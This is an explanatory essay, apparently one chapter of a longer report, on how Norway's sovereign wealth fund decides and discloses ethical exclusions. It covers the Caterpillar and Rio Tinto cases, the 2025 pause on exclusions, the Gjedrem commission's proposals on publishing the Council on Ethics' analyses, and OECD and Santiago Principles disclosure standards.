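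When the Council took up a case, its staff wrote to the company with questions, consulted experts and searched public sources. They sometimes hired consultants to inspect factories or plantations. These inspections generally covered several companies in the same industry or country so that staff could compare the results. In 2025 the Council worked on 395 cases involving 363 companies. It contacted 76 companies and met 24 of them.

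The Council opened 261 cases in 2025 and closed 174 of them during the year without making a recommendation or passing information to the bank. Only eight had led to a recommendation to exclude by the end of the year.

If the Council intended to recommend exclusion or observation because of a company's conduct, it sent the company a draft and invited comments. Eramet, a French mining company that operates a nickel mine in Indonesia, used this process to dispute a central fact. The Council believed the mine threatened the O'Hongana Manyawa, one of the country's last uncontacted Indigenous peoples. Eramet denied that uncontacted people lived in or near its concession and cited recent investigations. The Council gave more weight to an environmental assessment from 2010 and to later surveys that confirmed it. It added that the mine would affect these groups even if they all lived outside the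 concession. Readers can see what evidence the Council chose between and why it chose as it did, even if they think it chose wrongly.

The Council then sent its final recommendation to the bank. If the bank excluded the company, the Council reviewed the case every year and could recommend readmission. Between 2015 and 2025 the bank readmitted 20 companies.

### Who decided, and when the public found out

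Under the 2004 guidelines, the Ministry of Finance decided which companies to exclude, following the Graver committee's view that the fund's owner, not its manager, should remove clearly unethical investments. New guidelines adopted in December 2014 gave the decision to the Executive Board of Norges Bank, the fund's manager. The Council sent its recommendations to the bank from 1 January 2015.

The transfer had a practical advantage because the bank already voted the fund's shares and talked to companies, so it could compare exclusion with other ways of reducing the risk. The guidelines required it to consider whether using its ownership rights would work better before excluding a company.

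The transfer also changed who had to answer for a decision. Before 2015, parliament could ask the finance minister to defend an exclusion because the ministry had made it. In 2025, the Trump administration protested against the exclusion of Caterpillar. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, replied that the government does not assess individual companies and that the bank's choice was "not a political decision", according to Construction Briefing's *Trump administration ‘troubled’ by Norway wealth fund’s divestment from Caterpillar*. This separation may protect the Council's work from diplomatic pressure, but it also puts one more body between the decision and the politicians whom voters can remove.

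Norges Bank usually gave only brief reasons when it agreed with the Council. In its *Decision on exclusion* for Eramet, the bank said its board had not independently assessed every aspect of the Council's recommendation but found it sufficiently well supported. The bank also said that other measures were not appropriate, without explaining why. The full argument for exclusion was in the Council's recommendation.

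The fund sold its shares before the public learned of an exclusion. The Graver committee wanted recommendations to be public, but it let the ministry delay publication if necessary to sell the securities in a financially sound way. If traders knew that the fund had to sell NOK 24 billion of shares in one company, they could sell first and lower the price the fund received.

The bank then published its decision, and the Council published its recommendation at the same time. The Caterpillar recommendation became public after less than eight weeks, and the Eramet recommendation after almost six months. Both companies could comment on a draft before the Council issued its recommendation. Parliament, the press and other shareholders could question the decision only after the shares had been sold.

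### The Caterpillar recommendation

The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) is a good example of the Council's method because the company's involvement was indirect. The fund owned 1.23% of Caterpillar, worth NOK 24.4 billion. The Council alleged that Israeli authorities used the company's D9 bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully in Gaza and the West Bank. It applied section 4(b) of the guidelines, which covers serious violations of individuals' rights in war or conflict.

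The Council first had to show that the destruction was unlawful. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power to destroy property unless military operations make this absolutely necessary. The Council relied heavily on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2024. The court had found that Israel broke the law by demolishing homes as a punishment and by demolishing buildings on a huge scale for lacking permits that it rarely granted to Palestinians.

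The Council used figures from the UN's humanitarian office to show the scale of the destruction. The office had recorded 12,936 demolished properties in the West Bank and East Jerusalem since 2009, including more than 4,500 homes. The Council also cited a World Bank estimate that the war had destroyed almost 300,000 homes in Gaza.

The Council then considered whether Caterpillar contributed. The company told the Council in November 2024 that it had never sold the bulldozers directly to the Israeli army. It sold civilian machines to the US government, which transferred them to Israel, where others added armour and weapons. Caterpillar said it was hard to monitor how customers used its equipment, and pointed out that the American authorities carried out their own assessments.

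The Council accepted that makers of ordinary construction machinery can rarely be held responsible for what later owners do with it. It thought this case was different because Caterpillar knew where the machines were going. The company had confirmed that Israel was the only country to receive D9s through the American programme, apart perhaps from a couple of vehicles once delivered to Egypt.

The Council had considered Caterpillar in 2024 but dropped the case because deliveries had stopped. In spring 2025 the US government allowed them to resume, and on 28 May Caterpillar confirmed that it had a new order. The Council sent the company a draft on 12 June and received no reply. On 2 July it concluded that there was an unacceptable risk that Caterpillar would contribute to serious violations, and recommended exclusion. The bank agreed and announced its decision on 25 August.

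Caterpillar's defenders can dispute the Council's argument at several points. The Council acknowledged that some military uses of the bulldozers might be lawful, and it did not estimate how much of the unlawful destruction the bulldozers caused. It was also less careful about Gaza than about the West Bank, where it could rely on the court's findings. It wrote that "numerous credible and authoritative sources" considered the destruction in Gaza unlawful, but did not name them at that point. It also gave little direct answer to Caterpillar's claim that the American government was already checking these sales. These gaps do not show that the conclusion was wrong, but critics could find them quickly because the Council had set out its facts, its rule and its reasoning in nine pages.

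### When the bank chose otherwise

The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Rio Tinto PLC and Rio Tinto Ltd* (2025) concerns Mineração Rio do Norte, a joint venture that mines bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in the Brazilian Amazon. Rio Tinto owns 22% of it. The venture planned to expand its mining into intact rainforest from 2026 and completely clear about 64 square kilometres. The Council held every partner in a joint venture responsible for the venture's actions, and recommended excluding Rio Tinto and South32, an Australian company with a 33% share. The third partner, Glencore, was already on the exclusion list because of its coal business.

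Rio Tinto replied that it promoted "best practice" at the mine. The Council answered that it would expect this of any company, and that good practice did not change how much forest the mine would clear. It accepted that the joint venture was doing what it could to restore forest elsewhere on the site, but cited research showing that recovery would take decades, if it was possible at all.

In May 2025 Norges Bank decided to keep the shares. Its board asked NBIM to engage with both companies on reducing serious environmental damage over five to ten years. The fund's holdings in Rio Tinto and Caterpillar were worth similar amounts, so size alone cannot explain why the bank treated Rio Tinto differently from Caterpillar. The fund had NOK 22.5 billion in Rio Tinto at the end of 2024, according to IPE.

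The guidelines allowed the bank to consider the breadth of a company's operations, how closely the company was connected to the violation and whether it was doing what could be expected to reduce the risk. On those grounds, there is a reasonable case for engaging with a global mining company that owns less than a quarter of one troubled mine. The Graver committee had also argued that an owner should sometimes stay invested and use its influence.

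But the same committee warned that a small shareholder has least influence when managers are pursuing a deliberate strategy they are willing to defend in public, which fairly describes the mine's expansion. If the joint venture keeps to its plan, it will start clearing the forest long before the engagement is due to end, and the fund will be a part-owner throughout. Rio Tinto told Reuters that it was already discussing the mine's reforestation work with NBIM (*Norway’s wealth fund to engage Rio Tinto, South32 over environmental concerns*), but the Council had judged reforestation an insufficient remedy.

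The bank usually followed the Council's advice. Between 2015 and 2025 it excluded 88 companies on the Council's recommendation and placed 23 under observation, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. The Council had recommended excluding seven of those 23. The bank chose engagement for ten more companies, which the Council had no power to recommend. So the bank followed the advice for 104 of 121 companies, or about 86%, though a company that moved from observation to exclusion may be counted twice. The figure also overstates how often the two agreed on difficult cases, because product exclusions followed almost automatically from the rules.

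Publishing both documents was most valuable when they conflicted. Without the Council's recommendation, the public would have known that the fund was talking to Rio Tinto about the environment, but not that an independent body thought the fund should sell.

### Selection, speed and threshold

A company's chance of being investigated depended partly on where it operated. More than half of the companies in the fund at the end of 2025 were Asian, but Asian companies made up only 29% of those the Council assessed that year. The Council acknowledged that its monitoring services covered emerging markets less well, because most investors care more about large Western companies. In some countries, journalists and campaigners also face threats, so misconduct may go unreported.

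By value, however, Asian companies made up only 18% of the fund's shares, so on that measure the Council gave them more than their share of attention. It also tried to correct for gaps in news coverage by reviewing whole industries, such as casinos, and by commissioning its own factory investigations. After 2021 it could give more weight to a company's refusal to share information, so withholding information became a less reliable way to avoid exclusion.

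The Council also worked slowly. Of the 395 cases it handled in 2025, 70 dated from 2023 or earlier, and 11 companies left the fund that year before it reached a conclusion about them. It replied, in effect, that careful work takes time. In a corruption case, for example, it has to find a pattern across several incidents and then check whether the company's controls work in practice. This is a persuasive explanation for part of the delay, but the Council's nine staff also had an average of about 40 companies each to cover, and a larger budget would probably have shortened the wait.

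The high threshold for exclusion was a political choice. The Mestad committee wanted it to depend on how serious a violation was and how closely the company was involved, so the Council did not act on many real abuses of workers' rights that were not serious or systematic enough. In the foreword to the Council's annual report for 2025, its chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, wrote that people debating the fund's investments in conflict areas had overlooked many of the nuances in what "contribution" meant under the guidelines. He said that the Council followed the guidelines' wording and the guidance that parliament had approved, "not opinions expressed in the public debate". Citizens who wanted a lower threshold therefore had to persuade parliament.

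It is much harder to check whether the Council applied the threshold consistently. The guidelines required it to publish its principles for selecting companies, and its recommendations once the bank had decided, but not its reasons for dropping a case. An outsider could compare Eramet with Rio Tinto, but not with a mining company that the Council had investigated and cleared without public explanation.

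## Why did Norway suspend exclusions, and should the reasons stay public?

Ten weeks after Norges Bank announced that it had excluded Caterpillar, Norway's parliament suspended the procedure that led to that decision. The government feared that the Council on Ethics would next recommend selling some of the largest companies in the world. It appointed a commission to propose new rules. In October 2026 the commission recommended that Norges Bank alone choose how to respond to a company's misconduct, and that the bank decide whether, when and in what form to publish the Council's analysis. Under those rules, Norwegians could lose the documents that had let them check why the fund sold a company.

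### From Caterpillar to the pause

Pressure on the fund began in Norway. In August 2025 it was criticized there for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and it started selling some of the shares, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). On 25 August, Norges Bank announced that it had also excluded Caterpillar and several Israeli banks.

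The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the Caterpillar decision, which it thought rested on "illegitimate claims" against the company and the Israeli government. A Republican senator suggested retaliatory tariffs on Norway, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, a leading article from November 2025. Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд*, which draws on Bloomberg, reported that prominent Republicans also wanted visa restrictions on the fund's managers. Norway already faced a 15% American tariff.

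Norwegian campaigners also wanted the rules changed, but in the opposite direction. In *Helhetlig gjennomgang og styrking av det etiske rammeverket for SPU* (2025), the civil society network ForUM asked the governing Labour Party on 13 October for a full review. It complained that assessments varied and that the thresholds for exclusion were high, and it thought the system was poorly suited to wars and crises. Ten days later the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament that the ethical framework needed a review. He wanted one mainly because he thought the rules might exclude too much.

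Parliament voted for the review and the pause on 4 November. Labour, which governs without a majority, won the vote with the support of the right-wing opposition, while most of its usual allies voted against. Ingrid Fiskaa, a member of parliament for the Socialist Left Party, said that fear of President Trump had undoubtedly motivated the pause's supporters. The government denied that it was motivated by concern about upsetting the United States, according to a Reuters report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

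The timing doesn't show who is right. Selling shares in a large American technology company would have both threatened the fund's returns and angered Washington, so a minister worried only about returns would have acted much like one worried about Trump.

### What the Council may still do

Three days after the vote, the Ministry of Finance replaced the old guidelines with temporary ones. It explained them to the Council and Norges Bank in a letter, Finansdepartementet's *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2025). The list of prohibited products and conduct did not change. The Council must still monitor the fund's companies against that list, may still contact them, and must tell the bank about any it might need to follow up.

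The Council may not recommend that the bank exclude a company or place it under observation. The ministry also removed the rule that let companies comment on draft recommendations, since there would be no drafts. The Council can still recommend lifting an existing exclusion, according to a 2026 report commissioned by LO, Norway's trade union confederation.

Norges Bank may not exclude companies or place them under observation either. It can talk to the companies the Council identifies, vote at their meetings or sell their shares under its ordinary investment mandate.

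The bank has limited power to sell a company's shares without excluding it, for reasons the government set out in the commission's terms of reference, Regjeringen.no's *Vedlegg II til kongelig resolusjon 7. november 2025* (2025). When the bank excluded a company, the company also left the benchmark index that the fund is meant to follow. An ordinary sale leaves the company in the index, and the ministry gives the bank only limited room to depart from the index. The bank must justify such sales by the fund's risk and return, and it has made them only for relatively small holdings, so it could hardly sell a holding as large as Microsoft this way.

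As a legal safeguard, the ministry expects the bank to seek advice if it is unsure whether an investment conflicts with Norway's obligations under international law, and to sell if necessary. The ministry considers the risk of such a conflict low but does not rule it out. It also asked for greater vigilance and faster reactions when a war suddenly changes conditions in a country. Just before the commission finished its work, Reuters reported that the fund had made no divestments since the pause began.

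### The trouble with very large holdings

Tollersrud (2026) reports in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, an analysis for the broadcaster NRK, that Stoltenberg thought there was an imminent danger that the argument against Caterpillar would lead the fund to sell its shares in a large American technology company. According to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, Stoltenberg told the Financial Times that the pause was meant to spare the fund from having to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, over their work for Israel. His concern was plausible. In July 2025 Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur, had criticised all three companies for their part in the Israeli economy. The United States then imposed sanctions on her.

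The three companies made up $103 billion of the fund's $1.9 trillion at the end of June 2025, or about 5%. A sale of all three would have been roughly 43 times as large as the $2.4 billion Caterpillar sale. By autumn 2026 ten companies, most of them American technology firms, accounted for more than 20% of the fund's shares. Returns from the fund pay for about a quarter of Norway's public spending, and Stoltenberg argued that such concentration makes individual decisions much more consequential than before.

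But the old rules left exclusion for misconduct to the bank's discretion, so they did not require any of these sales. The bank had kept Rio Tinto against the Council's advice only months earlier. The Council had also treated Caterpillar as an unusual case because the company knew where its bulldozers were going. A technology company with a direct contract might know its customer even better, but its products have far more innocent uses. The outcome would have depended on facts that the Council had not yet set out in any published recommendation.

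The government still had reason for concern. The guidelines did not limit the number or size of the companies the bank could exclude, and the bank usually followed the Council's advice. The bank would have found it awkward to reject a published recommendation against Microsoft that used the same reasoning it had just accepted against Caterpillar.

The commission's terms of reference include several possible grounds for not excluding a company. The government asked whether the rules should distinguish products built for one purpose from those with many uses, whether they should take account of a company's duty to obey the law at home, and whether they should consider what share of a company's business is linked to the violation. The last of these would favour large companies, because a firm that earns 1% of its revenue from a wrongful contract could be safer from exclusion than a small supplier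 that depends on one, even if the larger firm does more harm.

Diversification is a better reason for caution, although it supports arguments on both sides. A fund with over a fifth of its shares in ten companies already depends heavily on their fortunes. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) itself wrote to the ministry about the dangers of concentration and geopolitics on 2 September 2026, in *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Yet a fund that aims to own a slice of the whole world market must hold the market's largest companies.

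### What the Gjedrem commission proposed

Svein Gjedrem, who used to run Norges Bank, chaired the nine-member commission. It delivered its report, *En ansvarlig, finansiell forvaltning* (Responsible Financial Management), on 15 October 2026, and the government published it the same day on the Regjeringen.no page *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

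The commission kept two obligations that a unanimous parliament had endorsed in 2021. The fund should earn returns for present and future generations and avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. Parliament had considered the two equally important, according to the Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the commission would let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance objected that this would weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice.

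The most controversial proposal would let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, but only if they are based in a country that is allied with Norway and is a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fund could buy shares in Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. Norway is buying frigates from BAE, and Stoltenberg calls it a paradox that the fund cannot invest in the companies that supply NATO's deterrent.

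The procedural proposals attracted less attention but matter more for disclosure. The Council would remain independent and keep assessing the risk of serious violations, but it would no longer recommend a remedy. Norges Bank would normally try to influence the company first and exclude it only if that failed, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one of the commission's members teaches.

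| | Before the pause | Since 7 November 2025 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Council sends the bank | A recommendation to exclude or observe a company | Information about companies that may need follow-up | An analysis of the risk, with no recommended remedy |
| What the bank can do | Exclude, observe or engage | Engage, vote, or sell within its ordinary mandate | Engage first as a rule, and exclude if that fails |
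| What the public can read | The bank's decision and the Council's full recommendation | No new exclusions or recommendations to exclude | Which companies the bank excludes and why, but the Council's analysis only if the bank agrees |

Early accounts of the report differed on what would be published. Tollersrud wrote that the Council's advice to the bank would not become public. NHH emphasised that the names of excluded companies, and the reasons for excluding them, should remain public. Both can be true, because the bank could publish its own reasons and withhold the Council's analysis. But the bank's reasons have usually been brief, as they were for the mining company Eramet. If the bank published only a page like that, it would give reasons but leave out most of the evidence.

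If the Council no longer recommends a remedy, the public will also lose open disagreements like the one over Rio Tinto, even if the bank publishes every analysis in full.

### The sale or the announcement

The government asked the commission to consider whether the publication of decisions and recommendations should change. Stoltenberg had told Reuters that publishing the reasons for a sale created dilemmas. A few months before the Caterpillar decision, the government had been more supportive of transparency. Its white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) called transparency important to the fund's legitimacy and to the confidence of parliament and the public, but accepted some limits to protect the fund's financial interests.

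Secrecy would probably have delayed the American protest only a little. In a narrow sense, the announcement did trigger it. The fund sold its Caterpillar shares before outsiders knew about the decision, and the State Department objected only after the bank had made it public. But NBIM publishes its holdings, so somebody would eventually have noticed that a $2.4 billion stake was missing and asked why.

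The State Department objected to the decision and to the claims behind it. A shorter explanation would have given the department less to dispute, but it would also have made it harder for Norway to show that the fund had acted on evidence about particular bulldozers and not out of hostility to Israel.

Publication alone is unlikely to have caused the suspension. Norway kept the system running for two decades while publishing its exclusions, including those of the American companies Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. By 2025, a war had also divided Norway from Washington, the American administration was willing to use tariffs against allies, and the fund had grown far more dependent on a few companies. Because so much had changed, comparing 2025 with earlier years cannot isolate the effect of publication.

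Publication probably contributed more to the suspension by giving campaigners a precedent. Once the Council had explained why supplying bulldozers could count as contributing to a violation, campaigners could ask why supplying digital services did not. If the bank had sold Caterpillar without explanation, it would have been freer to treat Microsoft differently. Published reasons are supposed to constrain later decisions, though a government that wants flexibility will see that as a drawback. Stoltenberg's worry about where the argument would lead suggests that the Council's reasons did constrain them.

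The commission's proposal does little to prevent retaliation, because foreign governments would still learn the name of every excluded company, which is the information most likely to anger them. Norwegians, meanwhile, could no longer be sure of seeing the evidence.

### Reasons for discretion

Retaliation is still a serious danger for a fund with more than half of its assets in the United States. The government warned in the Ministry of Finance's March 2026 white paper, *The Government Pension Fund 2026*, that other countries might see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. According to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*, the commission also warned that others may increasingly see ethical investment decisions as political and take countermeasures.

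Norges Bank's governor, Ida Wolden Bache, has remarked that expectations of the fund at home and abroad are diverging. In May 2026 she told parliament's finance committee that international trade and integration had helped the fund grow and were now under challenge (Bache (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*). In 2025, for example, many Norwegians thought the fund was selling too little while Washington thought it had sold too much, so no explanation could have satisfied both.

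Even so, the threats of 2025 are weak evidence that the reasons should be secret. American politicians threatened Norway over a sale, and the surest way to avoid such threats is to sell less. A government may decide to do that, but it should then defend the choice as a limit on exclusions. If the Council's analysis were kept private, voters could not see which serious violations the fund had decided to tolerate.

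The bank has a good reason to delay publication, because traders might otherwise sell ahead of the fund, but the old procedure already dealt with this by publishing only after the sale. A $103 billion sale would take longer and might need a longer delay, but the same solution would work. The larger financial cost would come from no longer owning the shares. Alphabet's share price, for example, had risen 51% in 2025 by the time of parliament's vote. A fund that had sold would have missed later gains whether or not it published its reasons.

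The commission also worried that an exclusion by the world's largest sovereign fund can be a heavy burden on a company, so it wanted the bank to be very careful in how it communicates one. This is a fair concern, especially because the Council never had to prove a company guilty. But a company listed with little explanation may be worse off than one that can respond to a detailed case. The old procedure protected companies better by letting them comment on a draft.

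Confidentiality is easiest to justify during engagement. A company may share more with an investor, and find it easier to change course, if it does not first have to fight a public accusation. Since the commission wants the bank to try engagement before exclusion, many analyses would reach the bank just as a private dialogue was beginning. That would justify withholding an analysis until the dialogue ends, but not permanently. A temporary delay could easily become permanent if the engagement is long, and the bank's engagement with Rio Tinto could last ten years.

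There is also a democratic argument for political control. GlobalCapital argued that politicians should probably take the big decisions when a quarter of state revenue and a country's foreign relations are at stake. Voters can remove politicians but not the Council. The commission's proposal, however, would give the extra power to the central bank. If the aim is democratic control, parliament could set a public limit on how much of the fund the bank may exclude, or require the minister to decide the largest cases and answer for them.

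### Reasons for publication

Svein Richard Brandtzæg, the Council's chair, has argued most forcefully for keeping the old model. He wrote on the business news site E24 on 28 October 2026 that the model had made the fund's ethical practice consistent, predictable, thorough and open, which helped take politics out of exclusion decisions. He accused the commission of dramatically weakening the fund's ethical compass. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that he will stay until the government makes its final decision but will resign if the proposals pass. He said he could not remain while the fund's ethical flagship became a powerless advisory group.

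Brandtzæg is defending his own institution, and his claim about consistency is only partly convincing. A year earlier, ForUM had complained that assessments varied, and outsiders could not check the cases that the Council dropped, although they could compare those in which it recommended exclusion. Under the commission's proposal, the bank would choose which analyses to release and could publish those that made its decisions look sensible, so even that comparison would be unreliable.

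The claim that the old model kept politics out looks weak after 2025, when the fund's ethics became one of the most political subjects in Norway while every recommendation was still public. But the procedure did give individual decisions some protection. When the Trump administration protested an exclusion, Stoltenberg could reply that the bank had made the decision on independent advice. Parliament suspended future exclusions but did not reverse that one.

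Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, argues persuasively that weakening the Council will invite Norwegian and foreign interests to put more pressure on the authorities. If a foreign government wants the bank to spare a company, it will be much harder for the bank to give in when an independent body has publicly recommended selling it. If there is no recommendation and the analysis is confidential, critics have no way to tell whether the bank gave in or resisted.

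Other investors would lose a useful source too. The Council spent months or years on its investigations, and the government acknowledged in the commission's terms of reference that many investors abroad had followed the Council's recommendations and the bank's decisions. A small pension fund could not afford its own investigation of a mine in Indonesia. Most of this public benefit goes to people outside Norway. Companies and foreign governments care so much about an exclusion partly because a published case can persuade other investors to sell. A Norwegian government that considers only the fund's returns may therefore see this influence as a reason to publish less.

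Publication benefits Norwegians mainly by letting them check the bank's decisions. Amnesty International's Norwegian branch has warned that the commission's proposals could weaken accountability. The bank would decide both what to do about a company and whether the public may see the evidence for a different decision. Even an honest bank would be tempted to withhold an analysis that made its choice look bad.

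A fixed deadline for publishing the reasons would meet most of the legitimate concerns on both sides. The bank could keep an analysis confidential while it sold shares or negotiated with a company, then publish it after a set period. If it needed more time, it could explain why to parliament. A deadline would not prevent foreign retaliation, but neither would the commission's proposal as long as the bank keeps publishing the names.

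### The decision still to come

The government is putting the report out to public consultation and plans to present its own proposal in its annual white paper on the fund in spring 2027. Parliament is likely to vote in mid-2027, and the temporary guidelines will apply until new ones are ready.

The proposal to readmit the arms companies will have enough support in parliament to pass if the minority Labour government adopts it, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*. The right-wing Progress Party welcomed the report's approach, and the Conservatives called it a good starting point. The Greens and the Socialist Left Party, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, attacked the nuclear proposal, as did the leader of Labour's own youth wing.

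Most of this early criticism concerned the proposal on nuclear weapons. Labour could therefore drop or soften that proposal to satisfy its allies and still adopt the new rules on recommendations and publication, which have fewer vocal opponents.

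## What do ownership policies and stewardship codes require state investors to disclose?

Governments have agreed on guidelines for the companies they control, and sovereign wealth funds have agreed on principles for themselves. Some countries also have a stewardship code, a set of principles on how investors should monitor companies, talk to them and vote at their meetings. But no outside body made Norway publish its votes or its reasons for excluding companies, and none could have stopped parliament from suspending exclusions in November 2025.

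Most of these standards call for investors to publish a policy. Fewer call for disclosure of individual votes, and an investor that does not comply usually risks little more than embarrassment.

### What the OECD expects of a state that owns companies

The main international standard for direct state ownership is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). The OECD first issued the guidelines in 2005, and ministers adopted the current version on 3 May 2024. The OECD recommends that governments "take due account" of the guidelines, which are not binding.

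Under the guidelines, a government should publish an ownership policy. The policy should explain why the state owns companies, what role the state and other shareholders play in governing them, how the government will carry out the policy, and which office is responsible for what. The government should answer to parliament or a similar body for the policy and review it regularly. For each company, the government should also disclose why it owns the company and which public policy objectives it expects the company to pursue.

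Company-level disclosure makes informal political pressure harder to hide. Suppose a minister wants a state-owned electricity company to keep supplying remote villages at a loss. If the minister phoned the chief executive, the public would notice only that profits had fallen. A government that followed the guidelines would instead disclose the objective, fund it separately and publish the cost. It would then leave the company to do the job, and it would change its expectations only if the company's mission changed fundamentally.

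Under the guidelines, each company should also publish its objectives, whether it met them, and any financial help from or major dealings with the state. The government should publish a yearly report on all its companies, including their progress on public policy objectives. The United States has no such report, or even a consolidated list of its stakes.

The OECD's guideline on voting asks the state to attend shareholder meetings and use its votes effectively, but does not ask it to publish them. Publication matters less at a company the state controls than at one where it owns 1%. If the state holds 60% of the votes, anyone who knows the result of an ordinary resolution can usually work out how the state voted. Citizens would learn more from the minister's reasons for choosing particular directors. The OECD does call for board nominations to be transparent and based on merit, but a government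 could describe its selection process in detail without explaining any appointment.

The guidelines apply only to companies that the state owns or controls, usually through a majority of the votes or an equivalent power, such as the right to appoint most of the board. They do not cover companies in which a government only has votes through a pension fund or an asset manager, so they exclude the GPFG's thousands of small holdings. They probably also exclude the American government's 9.9% stake in Intel, which came without a board seat. Whether a golden share counts as control depends on the powers it carries. Stakes that a government holds temporarily after a bankruptcy are normally exempt. A government can therefore have considerable influence over a company without being expected to publish an ownership policy for it.

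A government that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty under them, so any real consequences would have to come from the country's own parliament, auditors or voters. An OECD committee reviews individual countries. It must also report on how governments are using the guidelines, first five years after the 2024 revision and then at least every ten years. The OECD acknowledges that implementation "still varies considerably between jurisdictions".

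### Norway's policy for the companies it owns directly

Norway has a published ownership policy for its direct stakes, which are separate from the GPFG. The current policy is the Norwegian Government's white paper *Greener and more active state ownership*, which the cabinet approved on 21 October 2022. It describes what the state owns, why, and how it behaves as an owner. At the time, the state owned 70 companies worth an estimated NOK 1.2 trillion, according to ESG Today's *Norway to Require State-Owned Companies to Set Science-Based Climate Targets*. It held shares directly in eight listed companies, according to the Norwegian Government's *New report to the Storting on state ownership*.

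Twelve ministries managed these companies. The OECD prefers a single owner but accepts several if one body coordinates them. A shared policy is especially useful here because without one, each ministry could expect something different of its companies.

The white paper is openly political. Its reasons for state ownership include keeping companies' head offices in Norway and preparing for emergencies. According to the Norwegian Government's *Introduction and summary* to the white paper, the governing parties had promised in their platform that state ownership would help to increase exports, develop green industries and create profitable jobs. They also wanted the state to be a more active owner to promote public interests such as the climate.

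The GPFG follows nearly the opposite principle. Norges Bank must use the fund's ownership rights independently of the ministry, and it presents itself as a financially motivated shareholder. The difference is defensible, since the state controls many of its domestic companies and owns them partly for reasons other than profit. But it means Norwegians who want to hold the state to account have to know which policy applies. They could fairly criticise a ministry for neglecting climate goals at a company it controls, but to make the same complaint against the GPFG, they would first have to show that climate change threatened the fund's returns.

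### From a goal to something a reader can measure

The Norwegian government turned the goal of "greener ownership", which is too vague to test, into more specific expectations of the companies it owns shares in. These cover climate, nature, risk management, reporting, working conditions and executive pay, among other subjects. On climate, the government expects companies to set science-based targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and to act to meet them. Each board then has to choose a target, which outsiders can compare with the company's results.

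Campaigners used the policy in this way against Equinor, the majority state-owned oil company. In a statement published by Sierra Club Canada, WWF Norway estimated from an industry database that emissions from the projects Equinor operates would rise by 22% between 2022 and 2030. WWF contrasted this with Equinor's target of cutting its net carbon intensity by 20% by 2030. It argued that the government's stronger focus on climate should have consequences for new oil projects, including Rosebank in British waters and Bay du Nord off Canada.

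The two percentages measure different things. Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of energy, so a company can reduce it while its total emissions grow, for example by adding wind power faster than oil. Equinor could therefore have met its target even if WWF's forecast was right. That forecast also came from an organisation that wanted the projects stopped.

A state investor's expectation of a company is easiest to enforce if the investor specifies the measure, the starting year and the activities covered. If the investor leaves these choices to the company, the company can choose a measure on which it expects to do well.

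State investors can also meet some expectations by producing a document. Investinor, a state-owned investment company, prepared a policy on corporate tax because the white paper called for one. Its board adopted the policy and sent it to all the companies in its portfolio. Anyone can confirm that the policy exists, and it may well influence how those companies behave. But a reader would need the companies' accounts to check whether they pay tax where they earn their profits.

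The government's expectations are not laws, although ESG Today's headline says that Norway will "require" the climate targets. The board still runs the company. If the board falls short of the expectations, the responsible ministry can raise the matter with it and eventually use the state's votes to seek new directors. The minister decides whether to act, and parliament can ask the minister why nothing has happened, using the white paper as a record of what the government said it wanted.

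### What sovereign funds agreed to publish

Sovereign wealth funds have their own standard, the Santiago Principles. According to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), a working group of 26 funds agreed on the principles in October 2008, and all IFSWF members have endorsed them voluntarily. The working group included funds from Norway, New Zealand, Singapore, China, Russia, Libya and several Gulf states, so the principles had to suit both democracies and autocracies.

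The funds mainly wanted to reassure the countries they invested in, whose governments worried that a foreign state might use its shares for political ends. The IFSWF's *Santiago Principles* repeatedly give trust in "recipient countries" as a reason for disclosure. A fund's own citizens are a secondary audience, though the principles call for a clear accountability framework and note that in countries such as Norway, Chile and Botswana the fund's owner answers to the legislature.

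Under Principle 21, a fund should publicly disclose its "general approach to voting securities of listed entities", including the main factors that guide it. The fund does not have to vote, and the disclosure need not include individual votes.

The accompanying commentary specifies that funds "should" disclose in advance whether and how they vote, and suggests doing so through a public statement that they vote to protect their financial interests. After voting, they "could also make appropriate ex post disclosures" to show that they still follow financial criteria. The change from "should" to "could" makes disclosing the voting record optional, so a fund can comply with a single sentence about its financial motives without revealing how it voted at any company.

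The principles are similarly general about exclusions. A fund that considers non-financial factors should disclose this in its investment policy. The commentary cites Kuwait, New Zealand and Norway, whose funds may exclude investments for legal, social, ethical or religious reasons. The fund should publish those reasons, but the text does not mention naming the excluded companies or explaining individual cases. Norway could therefore stop publishing the Council on Ethics' analyses and probably still meet the standard.

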